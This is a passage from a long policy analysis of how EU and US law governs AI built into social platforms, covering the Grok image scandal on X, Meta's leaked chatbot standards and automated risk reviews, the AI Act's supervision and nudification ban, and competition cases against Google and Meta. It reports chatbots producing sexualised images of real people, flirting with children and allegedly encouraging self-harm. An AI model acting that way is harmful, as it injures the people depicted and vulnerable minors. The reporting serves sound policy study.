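| TikTok: "For You" feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Provisional; TikTok disputes them |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | Provisional; Meta can reply |

The formal cases are slow. The Commission took almost two years to fine X for breaches it described in the decision as "self-explanatory". Fabbri points out that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence, for example by timing how long the advertising archive took to respond. The Grok case depends much more on internal documents and on terms that no court has interpreted. Even if it takes no longer than the first case, a decision will come in January 2028, two years after the scandal. The Meta case took more than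 two and a half years just to reach preliminary findings.

The threat of action seems to have worked faster. X announced its main restrictions on Grok 16 days after the editor's launch and two days after Ofcom opened its case. But Apple was also privately pressing the company, and several governments were threatening to suspend its services, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to Ofcom.

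Ofcom has also obtained quick results by negotiating with X. In May 2026, X promised to review suspected terrorist and hate content in Britain within 24 hours on average, and to assess 85 percent of it within 48 hours of a user's report, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). By its own figures, X met these targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled this material. X can meet the targets even if its moderators make wrong decisions.

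A similar agreement for Grok could limit how often it complies with requests to undress real people. Ofcom or an outside laboratory could check that limit with its own prompts, as the Reuters reporters did, instead of relying on X's figures. The agreement would improve the product well before any final decision, but only a decision can establish whether X broke the law in December 2025.

The fine for blocking researchers came too late to help them study the scandal. The Commission imposed it 24 days before the editor launched, and X's plan to improve access won approval more than six months after the worst of the images. If X had opened its data to researchers in 2023, they might have documented the requests to undress women that users were already making in the first half of 2025.

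### The free speech objection

American officials have attacked the DSA as censorship. A House Judiciary Committee staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), accuses the Commission of using the law as a weapon. The committee is investigating whether foreign rules lead companies to censor speech in the United States, and has subpoenaed ten technology companies. According to Jackson and Szóka's *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (2026), the committee's Republican members called the reasons for X's fine "weak and a pretext for censorship". The Republicans see the fine as part of a campaign against X for allowing open debate since Musk bought it.

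The Commission replies that the DSA is "content-agnostic" and gives it no power over lawful speech, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* reports. This is a good answer for the fine against X, because none of the three breaches was a failure to delete posts, and correcting the two about advertisements and data would give the public more information.

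The objection is also weak where the Grok case concerns child abuse images, which Vergnolle notes are the content whose illegality is least in doubt. It is stronger for pictures that are merely tasteless. The widely quoted counts include pictures of people in swimwear, so a regulator that pushed X to block everything counted would also suppress lawful pictures, including jokes such as the one Musk shared of himself in a bikini.

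Free speech is a more serious concern in the cases about ranking. Nearly all the posts a ranking system sorts are lawful, and X can reduce the system's risks only by changing which of them people see. The Commission can say that it regulates how the system works without taking sides between opinions. The difference is fairly clear if TikTok has to interrupt a long run of videos about weight loss. It is much less clear if X has to reduce a risk to elections, because the Commission would then be judging whether political posts reached the right audience.

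Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its strongest power, reserved for the most serious cases, is to ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because blocking could affect freedom of expression in Britain. Ordering X to switch off Grok's image editor would restrict much less speech than blocking X.

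The Commission has made its position harder to defend by keeping its reasoning secret. Its critics published the X decision in January 2026, but the Commission did not publish it until May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). In between, the public had to get the evidence for the fine from the politicians who called it censorship.

Musk responded to the fine by threatening the people responsible for it. Two weeks later, the US government announced visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four disinformation researchers. Outside researchers like those who first counted Grok's images now have to consider whether such work could lead the US to deny them entry, as well as whether X will give them the data.

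## Meta's chatbot rules and its internal risk reviews

Grok's failures could be due to one company's carelessness rather than to common ownership of the chatbot and the platform. Meta is a better test of the effects of common ownership because it has long had teams of risk reviewers, writes detailed rules for its AI, and funds an outside board that can overrule some of its decisions.

### The chatbot standards

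In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which replies Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. One of the examples listed as acceptable praised the body of an eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

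If trainers have to accept a flirtatious reply to a child, they have no reason to teach the model to avoid it. But the document can't show how often the chatbots behaved this way, because it was not a record of real conversations. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers.

Other rules were permissive too. Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. It could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it said the story was untrue. But the rules on sexual images of celebrities were strict. Meta AI had to refuse requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and if a user asked for a topless picture, it could show her with an enormous fish instead. A similar rule at xAI, properly enforced, would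 have prevented many of Grok's pictures.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He also admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

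Several departments had approved rules that contradicted Meta's own policy on one of the most sensitive subjects it deals with, though a bad example can slip into a document of that length. Senator Ed Markey pointed out in a letter to Meta that its staff had also written examples of chatbots talking to young children, even though the company bars them from its platforms.

Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned. The company declined to release the updated document, so outsiders can't read what replaced the rules it says it withdrew.

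Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling content and the platform producing it itself. Social platforms have years of practice at judging what other people write. When the platform's own AI writes the reply, the company is judging its own product, and a strict rule may make that product less attractive to users.

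### Who could stop a launch

Three months before the Reuters story, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described changes to another part of Meta's safety work. For years, teams of reviewers had examined new features for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. The reviewers worked for Meta, so they were not an independent check, but no feature could reach users without their approval.

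Internal documents obtained by NPR showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People may still review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants advice, but the team decides whether to ask them.

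Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", would keep using human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and would audit the decisions its AI made. Most changes to an app are small, so nine in ten may well be low-risk. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The product team also first judges whether its own project is novel, much as a platform judges for itself whether a feature is "critical" under the DSA.

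Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation, which she thought could cut duplicated work. She also thought a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it.

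EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that automated reviews cannot overcome flaws in Meta's policies. If a team wanted to give a chatbot a more flirtatious personality on teenagers' accounts, an automated reviewer relying on the August 2025 standards might find nothing wrong, because the standards allowed it. A human reviewer might object anyway. But Meta's own staff approved those standards, so automation can't explain the flaws in them.

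### Safety staff without independence

Meta has spent far more on internal checks than xAI's safety team of two or three people could cost. Responding to criticism of the new reviews, Meta said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. It can also test chatbots on a large scale. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) describes a WIRED investigation which found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, responded to questions about suicide, drugs and sex.

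Meta's chatbot did badly when the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested it in late 2025, a few months after Meta withdrew its rules on romantic chats with children. The result suggests that a large safety operation can still leave serious gaps. The test concerned violence, so it doesn't show that withdrawing those rules failed.

Employees who review their own company's products can read internal plans, question engineers and object before anyone outside knows that a feature exists. But the company can change their powers at any time. Meta's assessors could once block a launch, but management later gave many of those decisions to the teams that wanted to launch. An outside supplier's reviewers would not have answered to Meta's management, though they might never have seen most of Meta's features.

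Outside rules seem to have limited how far Meta could change its risk reviews. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required it to review products for privacy risks since 2012. Decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement. That doesn't guarantee a human reviewer for every feature, but Allyn and Bond suggest that European users may be somewhat insulated from the changes. European law, including the DSA, is a likelier reason for this difference than ownership, since Meta owns both the platform and the AI in the US and the EU.

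### What the Oversight Board can decide

Meta created the Oversight Board, a group of experts on free speech and human rights, to review its most important moderation decisions. The Board published more than 200 case decisions in a little over five years, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The Board cannot rule on an ordinary chatbot reply. At first, users could appeal only decisions about particular posts, but Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* describes a plan to let them appeal account penalties too.

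| Subject of the complaint | What the Board can do |
|---|---|
| A post, including an AI-made picture that someone has shared | Overrule Meta's decision to keep or remove it |
| A penalty on a user's account | Review it under a pilot planned for 2026 |
| Meta's rules on AI-made posts | Recommend changes, which Meta must answer but can reject |
| Meta AI's reply in a private chat | Hear no appeal, but publish general advice about chatbots |

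Meta adopted new rules for labelling AI content in response to the Board's criticism of its policy on manipulated media. By the Board's count, Meta has made at least some changes in response to 75 percent of its recommendations. But in September 2026 the Board still considered Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). It asked Meta to prioritise AI content that users report.

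The Oversight Board is also preparing advice on chatbots for teenagers. Its *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* announced research on age limits, parental controls and restrictions on what chatbots discuss. The research will lead to a nonbinding white paper for the whole industry. The Board is wary of excessive caution too, and objects that some companies limit access to adults instead of designing products that respect younger users' rights. In July 2026 it reported that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026).

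The Board wants to work directly with other AI companies, but Meta would have to agree to changes in the Board's governing documents. Engadget reported in spring 2026 that Meta had so far declined to proceed. Meta's executives once promoted the idea of the Board advising other social platforms, but Meta now competes with the AI developers the Board might advise, and Board members have seen confidential details of Meta's moderation systems. Its AI business therefore gives Meta a new reason to limit an outside check that it set up for its social platforms.

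Meta also has influence over the Board through funding. It has given the Board more than $280 million and says it has committed funding through 2028, although one of Engadget's sources said it had paid only part of the 2028 money. The Board's members don't gain from the launch of a chatbot, but Meta controls their budget and the subjects on which they can make binding decisions.

### Teenagers' access and the American cases

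Markey urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots, but Meta has instead given parents more information. In July 2026 it introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it let parents see the topics their children had raised in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Showing only the topics leaves teenagers some privacy, but parental controls help only if parents use them, and very few parents used Snapchat's.

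In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's developer to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children. Such an order does not accuse a company of breaking the law. The list includes companies that make AI for their own platforms, one that rents models from other developers, and developers with no large social platform, so the FTC evidently did not treat the danger as a result of one company owning both the AI and the platform.

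The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the press reports did not name every company involved, so it is unclear whether Meta is among them.

State attorneys general have gone further against Meta's social platforms. On 26 August 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 51 states and other jurisdictions, worth up to about $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land (2026). The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people and of collecting data from children under 13. Meta denies the accusations and admitted no wrongdoing.

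The settlement's main terms cover time limits, age checks, feeds and filters rather than Meta AI's replies. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as saying that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". His office also sent Meta a letter identifying investigations that the settlement does not end. The letter is not attached to the agreement, so the public can't tell from the agreement whether any of those investigations concern chatbots.

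The settlement creates a stronger reviewer than the DSA's auditors. Meta and a committee of states must choose the auditor together, although Meta pays. The auditor can examine internal documents, data and systems, and has the right to communicate with the attorneys general, as OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports. If the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta must write a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval, whereas X could decline the recommendations of its first DSA auditor.

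Meta still has some influence over the process. It sees each report in draft, and disputes about access go to its chief privacy and compliance officer before they reach the states. Michel Protti, who signed the settlement in that role, told staff in 2025 that the automated reviews were "empowering product teams". If the first reporting year begins with the auditor's term in late October 2026, the first final report will arrive around January 2028.

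The Center for Digital Democracy, an American campaign group, welcomes the settlement's new limits but argues that checking whether Meta switched on a feature is no substitute for outside scrutiny of the systems that decide who is a child. The auditor's access to data and systems partly addresses this concern. New Mexico did not join the settlement, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers it weaker than what his state won in court, according to Fortune (2026). A jury there found 75,000 violations of consumer law, and in August a court ordered Meta to pay $567 million and limit minors to 90 hours a month.

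The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in April, July and December 2026 concerned under-13s, addictive design and scam advertisements. The July findings covered Meta's recommender systems, but none of the three sets dealt with Meta AI's conversations with teenagers.

### Developers without a social platform

OpenAI faces similar complaints about minors, although it does not own an established social network. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors toward self-harm. Texas filed a separate case nine days later, alleging that the chatbot had in some instances encouraged suicide or given dangerous medical advice. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but if they are true, a chatbot can seriously harm children even without a social platform's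 ranking system or public threads.

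## The AI Act and the question of who supervises built-in AI

The DSA covers a chatbot only through the platform or search engine it belongs to. The EU's AI Act applies to the AI itself, including chatbots whose developers don't own a platform. Built-in AI falls under both laws, so two sets of officials may examine the same product for different risks.

### One chatbot under two laws

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained software that produces text or pictures, and a system, which is the product a company builds on it. The company that develops either one and puts it on the market is its provider, and a company that uses a system in its work is a deployer. OpenAI or Google provides the model for Snapchat's My AI and Snap provides the system, while a single group provides both for Grok.

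General-purpose models can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document them, pass information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also test them with hostile prompts, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act with its latest changes.

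A model provider's duty to inform companies that build on its model is less useful when both have the same owner. The Commission has opened a channel for these companies to report providers that break the rules. Snap could use it to report OpenAI or Google, but X is unlikely to report xAI.

The Act places far fewer duties on the chatbots themselves. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to be labelled. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring will not apply until 2 December 2027, and Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary chatbots fall outside them.

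### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA and the AI Act use the term "systemic risk" differently. In the DSA, it means the harm a very large service can do to society, whatever technology the service uses. The AI Act limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

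| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the assessment | A service and its related systems | A general-purpose model |
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities that match the most advanced models |
| Systemic risk | Four listed groups of harm | Serious harm specific to those capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market |
| Route by which harm spreads | From user to user | From the model into products built on it |

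Which harms the AI Act covers depends largely on how the word "specific" is read. On a narrow reading, the Act covers only kinds of harm that older models can't cause. Hardly any would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. A broad reading would include any harm from an ability that advanced models have, such as making pictures, so nearly all harms would qualify. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading but conclude that the law supports one in between, under which the danger must be significantly greater with the most advanced models.

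Undressing people in photographs probably fails that test, since less advanced image models already do it well enough to cause serious harm. The large number of such pictures on X could therefore be an obvious systemic risk under the DSA without counting as one under the AI Act. The Commission has some room to disagree, because it lists threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address.

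Hacker and colleagues also object that a model can lose its "most advanced" status when rivals release better ones, even though it remains as dangerous and widely used as before. Under the DSA, a platform does not escape the strictest duties because a competitor has built a more advanced platform.

### Risks that appear only in combination

Grok's image editor shows how two separate assessments can miss the same danger. The model's testers might check whether it helps people build weapons, and the platform's assessors might study how quickly moderators remove illegal posts. Neither would necessarily consider what happens when the chatbot itself posts altered photographs in public.

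The "reciprocal risk analysis" that Hacker and colleagues propose would cover this gap, because X would have to reconsider its DSA risks in light of Grok, and xAI would have to reconsider the model's risks in light of its use on X. Microsoft would have to study how Bing's chatbot changes what people find when they search, as well as how often the model makes mistakes.

A combined assessment could also change the remedy. A developer that finds its model biased can retrain it or filter its answers. If the model is built into a social platform, the company may also have to stop the ranking system from concentrating biased answers among vulnerable users, even if people then spend less time on the platform.

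The proposal would specify what a company has to assess, but a corporate group that leaves its own chatbot out of one report could just as easily assess it superficially in a joint one, so an outside reviewer would still have to check the result.

### When one assessment counts for both laws

Recital 118 of the AI Act spares companies some duplicate work. If a model is part of a very large platform, the DSA's risk rules already apply to it. The corresponding duties under the AI Act are therefore "presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge in the model.

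X is a hard test for this presumption because it published three DSA risk reports without mentioning Grok. Read literally, the recital could still protect xAI. The DSA covers the risk of sexualised images of real people, so the exception for uncovered risks would not apply, even though X, another company in xAI's group, failed to assess Grok's part in that risk.

A court would probably reject that reading. The presumption makes sense only if somebody has assessed the risk, and a recital can't override the Act's articles. The presumption also covers only *corresponding* duties. The DSA has no equivalent of the duty to publish a summary of training material, for example, so no DSA report could satisfy it. Hacker and colleagues propose a combined assessment, and think the presumption can work only if companies carry it out.

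The presumption is less useful to an outside supplier. OpenAI sells its models to many customers that are not very large platforms, so it has to assess those models regardless of what Snap writes in its report.

When lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, they kept the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit as the "first point of entry" for AI inside a very large platform. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Hacker and colleagues had criticised an earlier draft for leaving the advance review to the Commission's DSA staff alone. The final text allows those staff to ask the AI Office for its opinion but doesn't require them to.

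### What xAI, Meta and Google signed

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google as a signatory of the whole code and xAI of the safety and security chapter only. It does not list Meta or ByteDance.

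xAI said that it supports AI safety but that the copyright provisions were an "over-reach" and other parts would seriously harm innovation, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports. Both companies must still obey the Act. They have to show in some other way that they comply with the parts they didn't sign.

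Whether a company has signed the code is a poor guide to how it will handle sexual images. xAI agreed to the safety chapter five months before X launched Grok's image editor. Meta signed none of the code but had told its trainers to refuse requests for naked celebrities. The chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers are also supposed to consider risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four main dangers. xAI's small safety team had similar priorities, so the company could have addressed the chapter's main concerns and still overlooked the use of AI to undress real people in images.

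### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and seek access to their source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk in a model, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

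For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can also order a company to explain how a system works and to preserve its records. It can bring in outside experts, make a company's promises binding and inspect business premises in the EU. An inspection of X's Irish offices might reveal little about a model developed in the United States, so the power to demand access to the system will probably be more useful.

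### Which AI systems the Office supervises

In the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments to the AI Act, lawmakers made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same group
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one, whoever made the model

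The AI Office is therefore the sole supervisor in both situations. The first has exceptions for certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and courts, but an ordinary chatbot on a social platform falls under none of them.

| Product | Model and system from the same group? | Part of a very large platform? | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
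| Grok's public account on X | Yes | Yes | AI Office |
| Grok's separate app and website | Yes | No | AI Office |
| Snapchat's My AI | No | Unclear, since Snapchat's designation excludes messaging | AI Office if it is part of the platform, otherwise a national authority |
| Small undressing app built on another company's model | No | No | National authority |

The rule on companies in the same group means xAI could not move supervision of Grok to a national regulator by having one subsidiary develop the model and another run the chatbot. Common ownership also brings Grok's separate app under the Commission's supervision, although the DSA's strictest duties do not apply to the app.

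The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a newspaper used Grok to make illustrations, a national authority would supervise the newspaper's use. The Office's exclusive role covers only the AI Act, so data protection authorities and criminal prosecutors keep their own powers.

### For and against one supervisor

A national authority with few staff would struggle to examine a frontier model, and 27 countries could disagree on whether the same safeguard was good enough. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban on undressing tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Because the Commission is in charge, it can act against Grok on behalf of people in those countries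 without waiting for their governments.

The Commission also enforces the DSA, so one institution can now examine the model, the chatbot and the platform, which is close to what a combined assessment needs. But the recitals to the amendments allow officials to use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission may therefore have to request the same documents about Grok twice, and in the meantime each team may lack information the other has.

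The main argument against a sole supervisor is that if the AI Office doesn't act, no national authority can take over the case under the AI Act. A national authority can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. By comparison, Grok's account posted 4.4 million images in nine days. The Office can act sooner and without a request, but a national authority can't make it act.

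Political pressure is another concern. Vergnolle describes "intense pressure" from the US administration on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA. If that pressure worked on the Commission, it could weaken enforcement of both the DSA and the AI Act. The AI Office also has more than one purpose, since its lead scientific adviser is to support work on AI adoption as well as testing. The amendments entitle the Office to "adequate resources", but the amount still depends on the ordinary EU budget.

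Anyone can file a complaint with the Office about a provider it supervises, and people who work with AI companies can report breaches through a secure whistleblower tool. Former xAI staff who had concerns about Grok in 2025 took them to journalists. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and the national authorities.

A single supervisor is better for the few groups that own both a leading model and a very large platform, because few national authorities could match those groups' expertise. But the amendments would be safer if they let a national authority take temporary measures when the Office missed its deadline.

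### The ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026). For SpaceX's AI business alone, 7 percent of 2025 revenue would be $224 million.

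The ban applies to a provider that designed its system to make such material. It also applies to the provider of a general image generator, like Grok's, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. Safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse, and procedures for handling complaints. A provider that runs its generator through its own platform or website may also have to track and report misuse, which it could hardly do for a model that people download and run themselves.

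A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so a designer who uses a poorly protected generator for lawful pictures does not break it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore does not cover a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, and criminal law has to deal with such cases.

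The other main limits protect legitimate uses:

- Cartoons and other unrealistic pictures are outside the ban.
- A company may brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background if it doesn't make the picture more revealing.
- Doctors can use AI images of the body for diagnosis and treatment, even if a patient is unable to consent in an emergency.
- Authorities can create otherwise illegal material to investigate crimes, and testers can do so to check a system's safeguards, if national law permits it.

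The ban on intimate images of adults covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and this is the most important limit for Grok. If someone asks Grok to put a colleague in a bikini, the result will often be lawful under this rule, however humiliating she finds it. The ban would therefore not have covered many of the pictures that caused the scandal.

### Whether existing law was enough

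Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions or vigorous enforcement of existing ones. For Grok on X, the evidence favours enforcement, since the Commission already has a DSA case open and a further ban will not conclude that case. The DSA is also broader than the ban in one respect, because X may have to reduce the harm from bikini pictures even if each one is lawful.

Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the amendments, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". No single law specifically prohibited undressing tools, and regulators had mostly treated what they produced as a content, privacy or transparency issue. This gap is a good argument for a ban on separate apps and websites, which the DSA's strictest duties often don't cover. The ban applies to the tool itself, so the AI Office can act against Grok's own app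 even if no picture ever reaches X.

A breach of the ban may also be easier to prove in court than a failure to assess risk. To show that X broke its DSA duties, the Commission has to study internal documents and argue over terms such as "critical impact". Investigators checking whether a generator has reasonable safeguards can start by entering the obvious prompts and recording how often it produces the requested content.

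But most undressing tools do not belong to large companies. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short for a fair test, but fines will have little effect on anonymous operators outside Europe. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing about such apps, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). If a small operator built its tool on someone else's model, a national authority has to enforce the ban, and the authorities in Belgium, Austria and Croatia may not yet be able to do so.

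## Google and the law against favouring one's own services

Competition law sometimes stops a platform from giving its own chatbot the best place on the screen. The DSA and the AI Act do not, although they limit the harm that a chatbot can do. Lawyers use the term self-preferencing when a platform favours its own product over rivals' products that depend on the platform. Much of the European law on self-preferencing comes from a case about Google and online shopping that the European Commission opened in 2010.

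### Google's shopping boxes

Someone in Germany who searched Google for a washing machine in 2014 would have seen, near the top of the page, a box with pictures and prices from Google's own comparison shopping service. Independent comparison sites, which also gathered offers from online shops, appeared only as plain blue links. Google's ranking algorithms, including one called Panda, could push those links far down the results but did not apply to Google's own box.

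The Commission accepted that Google could put boxes in its results and demote pages it thought less relevant. It objected to Google doing both, because Google held its rivals to standards it did not apply to itself. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for doing this in 13 European countries.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) sets out the Commission's theory of harm, which runs roughly as follows:

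1. A comparison site needs visitors. More visitors attract more shops, and more shops make the site more useful.
2. People mostly click on the first three to five results and assume that the most visible ones are the most relevant.
3. Google's design therefore took visitors away from rival sites and sent more to its own.
4. Those visitors were a large share of the rivals' traffic, and the rivals could not replace them at a reasonable cost through apps, advertisements or social networks.
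5. Some rivals might close and innovation might suffer, which would leave shoppers with less access to the best services.

The Commission also argued that the boxes strengthened Google's position in general search. In 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, struck out this argument as too imprecise but upheld the full fine.

### When favouring is an abuse

On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal, but it did not ban all self-preferencing. A dominant company that treats its own products better than its competitors' does not, as a general rule, depart from "competition on the merits", the Court's phrase for winning customers with better prices, quality or innovation. Whether it does depends on the circumstances. In this case, Google dominated a market that newcomers could hardly enter, its rivals depended on traffic they could not get elsewhere, and it promoted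 its own service while demoting theirs.

In its defence, Google cited an experiment in which removing the boxes did not change traffic to rival comparison sites much. The Court answered that the experiment tested only half of the conduct. If Panda has already pushed a site to the fourth page, removing the box from the first page won't bring its visitors back. A proper comparison would have removed the demotion as well.

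Google also wanted the Commission to prove that its conduct could drive out a competitor as efficient as Google itself. The Court agreed that the law does not exist to keep less efficient companies in business, but held that the Commission need not run this test in every case. The test could not have produced reliable results in this market.

Under such a flexible standard, a company can't easily tell in advance whether a new feature is an improvement or an abuse. A technology industry association made this complaint in the case, unsuccessfully. The standard is also slow to apply. The case took nearly 14 years from its opening to the final judgment, and Google redesigned its shopping results several times during that time.

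### Tying, and the Facebook Marketplace decision

A platform can favour its own service without demoting rivals. In November 2024 the Commission fined Meta €797.72 million over Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand and other goods. Wolters Kluwer's *Facebook Marketplace* describes how anyone who logged into Facebook saw a Marketplace tile and could receive notifications about the service. The Commission found that Meta exposed people to Marketplace "whether they want it or not", giving it a distribution advantage that competitors could not match, according to JURIST's *EU fines Meta €797M over Facebook Marketplace anti-competitive advertisement model* (2024). It also found that Meta had imposed unfair terms on rival classified services that advertised on its platforms.

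To prove tying, the authority has to show that a company dominates the market for one product and attaches a separate product to it, so that customers can't get the first without the second. It must also show that the attachment is capable of shutting out competitors. SCL's *European Commission fines Meta €797.72 million over abusive practices benefitting Facebook Marketplace* (2024) reports that Meta was dominant in personal social networks across the European Economic Area. The slides *AT.40684* (2026) show that the Commission had also counted Snapchat and TikTok in that market.

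Meta AI looks much like Marketplace in this respect, since Meta has put it in front of people who opened Facebook to see their friends' posts. It would be harder to decide whether the assistant is a separate product or just a better search bar. People use chatbots without a social network, which suggests that it is a separate product. Even then, Meta could cite ChatGPT's large European audience as evidence that its rivals hardly need Facebook to find customers.

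In July 2026 the Court of Justice made tying cases easier to bring. In *Google Android* (2026), it upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google, which had required phone makers to install its search and browser apps if they wanted its app store. The Court also confirmed that people tend to stay with the apps they find on a new phone. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) explain in *Google Android, the Final Chapter* that the Court regards tying as inherently outside competition on the merits, so the Commission does not have to ask whether an equally efficient rival could have survived it.

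### Refusal of access, from newspapers to car screens

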